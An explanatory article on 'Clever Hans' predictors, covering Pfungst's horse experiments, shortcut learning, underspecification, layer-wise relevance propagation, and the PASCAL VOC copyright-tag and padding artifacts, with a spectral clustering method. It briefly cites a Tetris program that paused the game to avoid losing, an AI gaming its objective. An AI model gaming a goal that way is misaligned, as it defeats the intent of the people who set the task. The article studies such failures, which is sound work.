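# Explanation-based validation and test-set accuracy: how a low error rate can hide an invalid strategy

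## What a test score measures and what it leaves out

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who, around 1904, appeared to do arithmetic but couldn't. In machine learning, a model is called a Clever Hans predictor if it gives right answers by relying on something that happens to accompany them. Explanation-based validation looks for such models by examining how they arrive at their outputs, as well as counting how many outputs are right. The people who investigated the horse went through most of the same steps.

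Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed him to visitors and never took a fee. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how Hans answered questions, mainly by tapping his right forefoot. For 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine, then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, spelled German words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made a secret code seem unlikely. In September 1904, a group of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager who knew how trainers cue animals, watched him and found no trick.

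Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans numbered cards, sometimes so that nobody else could see the number. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 out of 31 when the two men knew the sum.

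The next experiment tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. Hans wore large blinders, and the questioner stood either in his view or out of it. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when the questioner was in view, but 2 of 35 (6%) when the questioner was out of view. In another 11 trials, Hans strained so hard to look around that nobody could tell what he had seen. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them can't account for the drop.

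Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. A questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. At the right number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movement on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result.

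At the courtyard shows, Clever Hans could normally see the questioner, who knew the answer. Another thousand questions under those conditions would not have hurt the horse's record. When the horse failed the first tests with blinders on, von Osten protested that the success of his teaching had entitled him to believe in the horse's powers of thought, and it is natural to reason the same way from a good test score.

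### How machine learning keeps score

A learned model is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the model's outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. A model could do that by memorising, so developers keep some examples out of training and use them afterwards to estimate how often the model errs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to split the collected data at random into a training set and a test set. The error rate is the share of test examples the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. A model that plays a video game has no answer key for each move, so its developers test it by letting it play and adding up the points.

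The random split brings in an assumption, that both sets come from the same distribution: the same sources, in the same proportions, with the same oddities. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity at stake as a risk:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $P$ the distribution that supplies inputs $X$ with their right answers $Y$, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong output. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the long-run error rate, which can be estimated from a test set. With 1,000 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.3 percentage points; with 10,000 it is 0.4. The method has served well because this guarantee is real, but it covers only average performance on future data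 from $P$. A larger test set from the same source makes the estimate more precise but gives no information about performance on data from other sources.

The formula depends only on how the model behaves on inputs drawn from $P$, so two models that behave alike on those inputs have the same risk, however much they differ elsewhere. If the data contain an artifact, a feature introduced by the way people collected or processed them, a random split puts it into the training and test sets at about the same rate. A model that relies on the artifact is then right on both sets, and this reliance does not raise its test error.

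In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 test photographs of horses have a small printed tag. Model V classifies every photograph based on the animal, while Model S uses the tag when there is one and the animal otherwise.

| | Finds among 200 tagged | Finds among 800 untagged | Score | Score after someone removes the tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 160 | 640 | 80% | 80% |
| Model S | 200 | 600 | 80% | about 75% |

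Once the tags are removed, S has to rely on the animal in every photograph, and it finds only three in four horses. The original test score doesn't reveal this weakness. The two models have the same average score even though they classify some photographs differently, and a leaderboard shows only the average. If S found ten more of the untagged horses in the original test, it would score 81%, and anyone choosing by test score would choose S.

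### Shortcuts and underspecification

Geirhos and colleagues call the general phenomenon shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. On test pictures with the same layout, nobody can tell which rule a network has learned. When they moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

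Nothing in the training data indicated that the network should classify by shape. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about equally good held-out scores. In a structural conflict, by contrast, the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. They give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, possibly based on information missing from the picture, so a model that ignores it scores lower on the test. The horse example is a conflict if S is at 81% and underspecification if S is at 80%. In a conflict, a valid model must score lower than the best invalid one, while under underspecification a valid model with an equally good score exists but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

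The clearest example from D'Amour and colleagues uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 10$ (invented values) both give growth of 0.25 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But the first pair predicts a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second predicts about 36%. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting procedure finds depends on its starting point.

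They then tested whether working systems with nearly equal test scores could also differ on other data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values and the order of its training data. On the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that did about equally well on British test data. The rank correlation between a predictor's British score and its score on people of other backgrounds was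 only 0.135.

The experiment shows that models with practically the same score, trained on the same data with the same code, can differ in ways that matter later. All 50 copies did badly on pixelated pictures, but that doesn't mean they relied on anything like a tag. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of ordinary objects in unusual settings, the spread was only about twice the usual one. The experiment was also done in 2020, with models that are small by present standards.

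Larger models and training sets have not eliminated the problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites studies in which large pathology models, trained on huge and varied collections, encode which scanner or laboratory a tissue slide came from. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes the problem to the test, as in the horse example. Validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will generalise. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which the silent segments of a widely used set of speech recordings were enough to detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy. Pauses may carry some sign of the disease, but a near-perfect score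 from silence alone makes the room or the microphone a likelier source.

### Three complaints in one word

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) centrally claim that a very low test error or a very high game score may come from what people would consider cheating instead of valid problem-solving. Their discussion touches on failure after deployment, social norms, and whether behaviour is human-like. These are separate complaints, and using the word "invalid" for all of them causes a good deal of confusion.

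One objection is that the strategy will stop working. This is a prediction about future error, so data can prove it wrong. Hans's strategy did stop working at a distance. He followed the head movement reliably at up to three and a half metres, but got nothing right beyond four and a half. Model S will do worse on photographs without tags. But if the photographs it is used on carry tags as often as the test photographs did, its score will hold and this objection does not apply.

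Another complaint is that the strategy breaks a rule people hold. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing, a strategy that would keep working in future games. They also mention a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. If the company had kept hiring as before, the tool might have predicted its decisions very well, but its preference for men would have been just as objectionable. No amount of test data can settle such cases, because someone has to state the rule first.

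When a model solves a task in a way a person wouldn't, that is a reason to examine it more closely, but it isn't a fault in itself. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recall a move by the Go program AlphaGo, in its second game against Lee Sedol, that an expert called "not a human move". The move decided the game in AlphaGo's favour. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues concede, the aim may be to do better than people.

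A valid strategy is one that keeps working in the conditions the model is meant for and follows the rules its users hold it to. Some of the literature is less strict. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, define shortcuts against an "intended solution", which they admit depends on who is judging. In their star-and-moon task, counting white pixels would be a good rule if moons were always smaller than stars.

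### Would a better test set be enough?

A sceptic could argue that explanations are unnecessary because better tests would also expose model S. If the tags are removed from the test set, model S drops to about 75% while V stays at 80%, and nobody has to inspect either model. Geirhos and colleagues want tests on systematically different data to become standard practice. D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to build them: report the score separately for each subgroup, test on data with a deliberate shift, or change one thing in each example and see whether the output changes. Any of these would expose model S. For instance, splitting its score by tag gives 100% on tagged examples and 75% on untagged ones.

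But a tester has to think of the tag before testing for it. A photograph also has a background, a border, a camera behind it, a compression format and a time of day, and a tester who doesn't know which of these matters can't vary them all in every combination. The horse pictures in one well-known benchmark contained a copyright tag for years before anybody noticed it. Stumpf, too, looked for the wrong kind of signal. He expected any unintended signal to be faint whispering through the nose, and he did not believe a horse could see movements that a circus manager missed.

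A developer who tests a model on one kind of shifted data also learns little about how it will handle other kinds. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examined language models on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measured how strongly success on one shifted test set correlated with success on another, after controlling for the ordinary test score. The correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models.

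Still, the sceptic is partly right, because testing on fresh data from the place of use requires no theory about tags. If a hospital tries a model on its own patients and the accuracy collapses, it knows enough to stop. *Model Science* (2025) finds a recurring pattern in which models do worse than first reported once someone validates them for a specific context. Similarly, the trials in which no one knew the answer showed that Hans couldn't count, but not how he had managed to look as if he could. Such tests don't explain the result or reveal problems in conditions that nobody has sampled yet. They also don't detect broken rules, so the Tetris program would pass on any number of fresh games. A score records performance, so inferring competence from it also requires knowing how that performance came about.

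Three kinds of evidence bear on that question. Attribution scores how much each feature of an input contributed to one prediction. For a picture, the result is a heatmap with the pixels that counted most in the strongest colour. Attribution is useful for forming an initial suspicion, and Samek and Müller note that a single test image can sometimes be enough to reveal a misplaced focus. Intervention means changing only the suspected feature to see whether the output changes, as with the blinders. A written explanation is text that a language model produces before or with its answer, describing the steps that supposedly led to that answer.

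An intervention can mislead if it is poorly carried out. Before he had large blinders, Pfungst had to use small ones that von Osten had altered. Hans may have been able to see over the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials no one could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those trials correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

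Explanations must meet a harder test, faithfulness, which means matching what actually determined the output. Von Osten explained Hans's answers by claiming that the horse could hear a question spoken only inwardly if the sound could reach his ears, and he ran trials to prove it. Hans answered incorrectly in 95% of the 20 trials in which von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, and correctly in all 28 in which he believed he had left it a path, as he had predicted. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans answered correctly even with the sound supposedly blocked, and did equally well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even silently. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

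## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its labels record which of 20 kinds of object, such as horses and boats, appear in each photograph. In a March 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that scored almost the same on horses. One relied on a copyright tag in the corner of some pictures. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already reported the tag and the same scores. The two papers share most of their authors, so the later one is a fuller account of the same finding, not an independent replication.

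The older design, a Fisher vector classifier, turns a photograph into a long list of statistics. It describes many small overlapping patches of the picture, in greyscale, by the edges they contain. It then compares these descriptions with 256 typical patch patterns learned from the training photographs and records how they differ from each one. It does this once for the whole picture and once for each of seven parts (three strips and four quarters), which gives about 330,000 numbers. For each of the 20 classes, a linear classifier multiplies every number by a learned weight, adds up the products, and marks the class as present if the total is above zero. The training photographs came from VOC 2007 itself.

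The other classifier is a deep neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs from the layer below and passes the sum on if it is positive. The network had already learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a new last layer with 20 outputs, one for each VOC class, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on photographs from the 2012 edition of VOC. They cropped and mirrored these photographs to produce 115,300 training samples.

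Few of the test photographs show a horse, so a classifier that always answered "no horse" would have high accuracy. VOC researchers therefore use average precision. To compute it, they sort the photographs by their horse score, highest first, and go down the list. At each photograph of a horse, they note what share of the photographs so far show one, then average these shares. If the only three horse photographs came first, second and fourth, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision would be about 92%.

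| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 6.32 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 24.46 |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 34.87 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | 12.13 |

Over all classes, the Fisher vector classifier scored 12 points below the newer model, but on horses it was almost level. Relying on the copyright tag raised its horse score because the tag appeared in the test photographs too. From the scores alone, the older design seemed to be good at horses, and anyone looking for problems would have started with the birds and the sheep.

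The Fisher vector classifier scored 80% on horses and between 42% and 60% on the other five animals, a gap that looks odd in hindsight. But the neural network also scored 20 points higher on horses than on cows, so horses may simply have been easier to recognise in these photographs. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the gap came from the copyright tag or from easier photographs.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

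Both papers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to see which parts of a picture a score came from. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced this attribution method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, it is easy to see that input $i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a generalisation of this calculation to models in which the inputs pass through many layers.

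The first requirement is conservation. The relevance scores $R_p$ of all the pixels should add up to the output that they explain:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The same should hold at every layer in between, so that no relevance appears or disappears on the way down. LRP begins at the output, whose relevance is its own value, and works backwards with this formula:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

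Here $j$ is a unit whose relevance $R_j$ is already known, and $i$ is a unit in the layer below it. $i$'s contribution to $j$, written $z_{ij}$, is the value of $i$ times the weight of the connection between them. The fraction of $R_j$ that $i$ receives is the fraction of $j$'s input that $i$ supplied, and the relevance of $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it.

A small network has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The first hidden unit adds the inputs, so $h_1 = 3$, and the second copies $x_2$, so $h_2 = 2$. The output is the sum of the hidden units, which is 5.

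The output's relevance is therefore 5. Of its input, 3 came from $h_1$ and 2 from $h_2$, so $h_1$ has a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ a relevance of 2. One third of $h_1$'s input came from $x_1$ and two thirds from $x_2$, so its relevance splits into 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. All of $h_2$'s input came from $x_2$, so $x_2$ also receives $h_2$'s relevance of 2. In total, $x_1$ has a relevance of 1 and $x_2$ a relevance of 4. The relevances in each layer sum to 5.

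An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In this network, the sensitivity is 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, whatever their values. If $x_2$ were 0, its sensitivity would still be 2, but its relevance would be 0 because it contributed nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP because they wanted to know what had produced a given output, not what would change it.

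The formula greatly exaggerates the inputs' relevance when their contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one input and −2.9 from another, for a total of 0.1, and has a relevance of 1 to pass down. Dividing by 0.1 gives the first input a relevance of 30 and the second −29, although the two still add up to 1. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and the user picks one for each layer. The following table applies four of them to this unit.

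| Rule | How it shares out relevance | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | In proportion to the contributions | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | As above, with ε added to the size of the divisor | 2.7 | −2.6 | 0.09 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = −1) | Positive contributions share α times the relevance, negative ones β times | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Flat | Equally, whatever the contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

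The right rule for a layer depends on what the layer does. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the basic rule on the final weighted sum, the epsilon rule on the step from patches to statistics, and the flat rule on the step from patches to pixels. They used the flat rule because the description of a patch doesn't show which of its pixels mattered, and the resulting heatmaps are coarse. For the neural network, they used the alpha-beta rule throughout. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* mixes rules within one network, with the epsilon rule for the last layer and the alpha-beta rule for the layers that scan the picture.

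The epsilon rule breaks conservation, and the table shows that over 90% of the relevance has vanished. *Analyzing Classifiers* acknowledges this but uses the rule with an epsilon of 100 because it gave the best heatmaps in a test. The test replaced parts of a picture's description with random material, starting with the parts that the heatmap ranked highest, and measured how fast the class score fell. The score fell faster than when the parts were replaced in random order.

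That test matters more than conservation. In the two-input network, relevances of 2.5 and 2.5 would be wrong but would still add up to 5. Beating a random order is a weak requirement, but it does show that the heatmaps were related to the model.

### The bottom left corner

For a photograph of a horse and its rider, the neural network's heatmap was strongest on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap had nearly all its relevance in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. Its average heatmap over many horse photographs was also strong in that corner and along the bottom. The network's average heatmap was strongest around the middle, where the horses usually are.

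About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset turned out to have similar tags at the bottom or bottom left. These pictures came from one online collection devoted to horses, so the tag was a good sign of a horse. Nobody had reported the tags in almost ten years of using the dataset. An attentive person could have seen them at any time, but Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the people who checked the pictures were looking at the objects they expected to find.

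The tag can also explain only part of the classifier's accuracy, because only a fifth of the horse pictures carried it. A classifier that recognised only the tagged horses would put those at the top of its list and rank the other four fifths more or less at random, so its average precision would be far below 80%. The Fisher vector classifier must have had other ways to find most of the untagged horses. Many of them were photographed at show-jumping events, and in these pictures relevance lay on the hurdles. When Lapuschkin and colleagues later clustered the horse heatmaps, the tags, the hurdles and the horses with riders fell into separate groups. The classifier thus resembles the invented Model S, except that what it used on untagged pictures was also partly a shortcut.

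Lapuschkin and colleagues predict that this classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world data. That is too strong if the only change is the missing tag, because removing it puts only a fifth of the horses at risk of being missed. The prediction is more plausible for a horse in a field with no tag, hurdle or rider.

### Removing the tag and adding it

The heatmaps suggested that the tag mattered to the Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by removing the tag from a horse photograph. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The neural network's output and heatmap hardly changed.

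They also tried the reverse, adding the copyright tag to a picture in which they had placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse before they added the tag, but reported one afterward.

The published demonstrations use very few images, at most two horse photographs with the tag removed and one car picture with the tag added. The meadow in the car picture is also a minor concern, since horses often stand on grass. Because the meadow was there both with and without the tag, the comparison does show that adding the tag changed the classification, but not that the tag would make the classifier label a car on a city street as a horse.

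Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared recall, the share of horses that a classifier finds, between test horses with the tag and those without. This evidence is weaker, but it covers the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on the tagged horses, while the network's was about the same on both groups. Tagged photographs might have been easier for some other reason, such as a good photographer, but then the network should have done better on them too.

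This kind of split can still point to the wrong feature, as the hurdles show. Both classifiers had higher recall on pictures with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps showed no relevance on the hurdle. They showed relevance on the horse, seen from the front in mid-jump, and on the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles tend to show horses in that pose, so the pose, rather than the hurdle, may have raised recall. Erasing some hurdles would have tested this directly.

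Editing one feature gives stronger evidence than a heatmap because the result doesn't depend on how anyone chose to distribute relevance. If the output changes when only the tag has changed, the tag affected the output, even if LRP is a poor method. A heatmap depends on the rule chosen for each layer, and it can be unstable. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) used LRP to explain why a network had classified a picture as a castle. LRP gave positive relevance to a lamppost as well as the castle. When they recomputed the heatmap many times with random parts of the network switched off, the lamppost's relevance was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

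Edits can also mislead, because an edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) gradually restored the pixels of a blurred aeroplane photograph. At one step the network's output for "aeroplane" was close to zero, and after a few more pixels it was nearly one. Such a jump is weak evidence that those particular pixels matter. Similarly, a classifier might stop recognising a horse because removing the tag left an odd smudge in the corner. Removing a patch of the same size from another corner would be a good control.

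Adding the tag to the car picture is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the tag than removing it from the horse picture. Damage to a picture can easily make a classifier fail to recognize what is there, but random damage to a picture of a car would be unlikely to make it answer "horse". Pfungst's deliberate head movements were strong evidence for the same reason, since they made Hans stop at wrong numbers.

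The heatmap was still indispensable, since it told Lapuschkin and colleagues what to edit.

### Boats and water

In the boat pictures, the neural network's heatmaps followed the outline of the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's relevance almost always lay on the water below it. A boat below the horizon received negative relevance, apparently because it hid some of the water. A person standing in front of the water also received negative relevance, although people appear in nearly a third of the boat photographs.

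Lapuschkin and colleagues then tried a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network still found evidence for "boat" in the shape of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". More than the water changed, since this was a different photograph rather than an edited one, but the result is what we would expect if the Fisher vector classifier relied on water.

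Relying on water to detect boats is different from relying on the tag to detect horses, because boats do float on water, while the tag entered the data through one website. A classifier that relies on water might work for years with a camera that overlooks a harbour. It would fail in a dry dock, and it would presumably also report boats in an empty harbour, which is the more serious problem for anyone counting them.

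To measure such reliance for every class, both papers compare the relevance outside an object with the relevance inside it. The VOC labels include a bounding box, a rectangle drawn tightly around each object. The outside-inside relevance ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

where $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the sets of pixels outside and inside the boxes. The 2019 version counts only pixels with positive relevance. Suppose that 200 such pixels inside the box have a total relevance of 8, and 400 outside have a total of 4. The averages are 0.04 and 0.01, so $\mu$ is 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that a relevant pixel in the background counted, on average, as much as one in the box.

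The Fisher vector classifier had higher ratios than the network for most classes. Its ratios were highest for boats and aeroplanes, where the background is water or sky. They were also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which often appear together in living rooms. They were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, and *Analyzing Classifiers* suggests that this is because a street background doesn't help distinguish the three. The network also used more context for indoor furniture than for most other classes.

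The Fisher vector classifier generally scored lower on classes where it relied more on context. Boats and aeroplanes were the exceptions, with high ratios and high scores. A good score is most misleading for these classes, and people can use the ratio to identify them without looking at a heatmap.

A low ratio is weaker evidence, because relevance inside the box may not fall on the object. Boxes are rectangles, so the box around a climbing aeroplane contains plenty of sky. Relevance can also fall on the object and still reflect a poor strategy. The Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep, but its heatmaps showed that it used the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape, and it reached only 50%. An average over a whole class may also hide reliance on a rare cue. *Analyzing Classifiers* doesn't name horses among the high-ratio classes, although horses were the class with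 the tag.

### Why the neural network did not use the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference to several causes. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for each strip and quarter of the picture, so a linear classifier can give a large weight to whatever appears at the bottom, where the tag always was. The same design would explain why the classifier relied on the water below the boats and the sky above the aeroplanes. The VOC 2007 training set was also small and not very varied, so it contained few examples that contradicted such a rule.

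The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose categories include "zebra" and "sorrel", a kind of horse. Before fine-tuning on the VOC photographs, it already had units that responded to the look of horses. Fine-tuning mostly had to connect these units to a new output, and the tag could add little.

This is plausible, but the comparison can't show which of the causes mattered, because the two classifiers differ in too many ways. They learned from different photographs, and if the tag is rarer in the 2012 edition of VOC, the network had fewer chances to learn it. The network also worked with smaller pictures, 256 pixels on the longest side compared with up to 480, in which small print is harder to make out. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives low resolution as one reason the network didn't use the sheep's wool. Training the same network from scratch on the 2007 photographs, at both sizes, would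 help to separate these explanations.

Later results contradict the conclusion in *Analyzing Classifiers* that deep networks in general rely on the object and ignore its context. The deep network in this comparison had learned to use a different artifact, in the class "aeroplane", which only the clustering revealed. Li and colleagues also found shortcuts in a ResNet-50 tested on VOC photographs. They searched for pictures that the network classified confidently and correctly, but where the strongest point of the heatmap lay outside the labelled object, and kept only those whose heatmaps had passed a test of faithfulness.

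In some of these pictures, the network had recognised a "person" by the horse or the motorbike. Li and colleagues then looked through the network's mistakes and found a photograph of a motorbike with nobody on it, which it had labelled "person". This resembles the example of the car with the tag, except that nobody had edited this picture. Li and colleagues show selected examples, so it is unclear how often the network made this mistake.

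## Clustering explanations to find strategies across a whole dataset

Reading every heatmap is impractical for VOC, which has 9,963 photographs and 20 classes, and even more so for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Reading only a few is risky. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that a heatmap may look fine only because that picture doesn't contain the artifact. If a cue appears in 1% of a class's pictures, someone who opens 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

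The neural network from the horse comparison had learned to use the edges of some aeroplane pictures as a cue. This was easy to miss, because its average precision on aeroplanes was 88%, its second-best result, and its aeroplane heatmaps were generally strongest on the body of the plane. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing a problem. They then grouped the heatmaps by similarity, using a method they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), and found a small group of aeroplane pictures with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges, where there was no aeroplane.

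### Padding as a sign of an aeroplane

The network accepts only square pictures, and most photographs aren't square. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side, filled the missing strips by repeating the outermost pixels, and cropped the result to 227 by 227. A 4:3 landscape photograph shrinks to 256 by 192, so it needs 32 extra rows at both the top and bottom. A central crop leaves 17 or 18 of those rows at each edge.

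Repeating the edge pixels turns a line of roofs into vertical streaks and clear sky into a smooth blue band. Someone photographing a plane in flight tilts the camera up, which keeps roofs and trees out of the picture, so smooth bands were a good sign of an aeroplane. Unlike the copyright tag, this artifact came from the people who built the model. They prepared the test photographs in the same way, so the test score did not reveal it.

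To check the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the aeroplane pictures square in other ways. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it to a square, or filled the added strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average output for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. With noise, the relevance at the edges disappeared, while the heatmap over the original photograph hardly changed.

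As with the copyright tag, adding the suspected feature to other pictures gave stronger evidence. Sky-blue strips raised the average "aeroplane" output across about 4,700 pictures without aeroplanes. Consistent with the heatmaps, the effect was larger for landscape pictures, which have strips at the top and bottom, than for portrait pictures, which have them at the sides.

These tests measure changes in the output, which can change considerably without changing the classification. Most of the relevance was still on the planes, and Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did not mainly depend on the padding. They also warn, plausibly but without testing it, that the network might detect many non-existent aeroplanes if connected to a camera pointed at the sky.

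### From heatmaps to eigenvalues

SpRAy first computes a heatmap, here with LRP, for every picture of one class. It then divides each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell, giving 400 numbers per picture. Grids of 5, 10 or 50 cells a side gave similar results.

The next step links each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps nearest to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, which is about 6 for 300 heatmaps if the logarithm is natural. The matrix $W$ records the links: $w_{ij}$ is 1 if either heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. A diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each heatmap. The graph Laplacian is the difference between the two:

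$$L = D - W$$

To see why this matrix is useful, imagine writing a number $f_i$ on each heatmap. Then

$$f^\top L f = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

which is small when linked heatmaps carry similar numbers. An eigenvalue of $L$ is a value $\lambda$ for which some non-zero $f$ satisfies $Lf = \lambda f$, and if the squares of the $f_i$ add up to 1, the sum above equals $\lambda$. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because writing the same number on every heatmap makes every difference zero. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, each part can have its own number and the sum is still zero, so there is a second eigenvalue of 0. The number of zeros is the number of separate parts.

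Take six heatmaps and let $k$ be 2. Heatmaps 1, 2 and 3 have their relevance in the bottom left corner, and heatmaps 4, 5 and 6 have it on the horse. The two nearest neighbours of each heatmap are the others in its group, so the links form two triangles. For each triangle,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $(1, 1, 1)$ gives the eigenvalue 0, while $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, -2)$ both give 3. The two triangles together have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two clusters.

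Now suppose that heatmap 3 also has some relevance on the horse, so that heatmap 4 replaces heatmap 2 as one of heatmap 3's two nearest neighbours. Heatmap 3 is still one of heatmap 2's nearest neighbours, so both triangles stay intact and the only change is a new link between heatmaps 3 and 4.

| | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | λ₄ | λ₅ | λ₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
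| One link between them | 0 | 0.44 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.56 |

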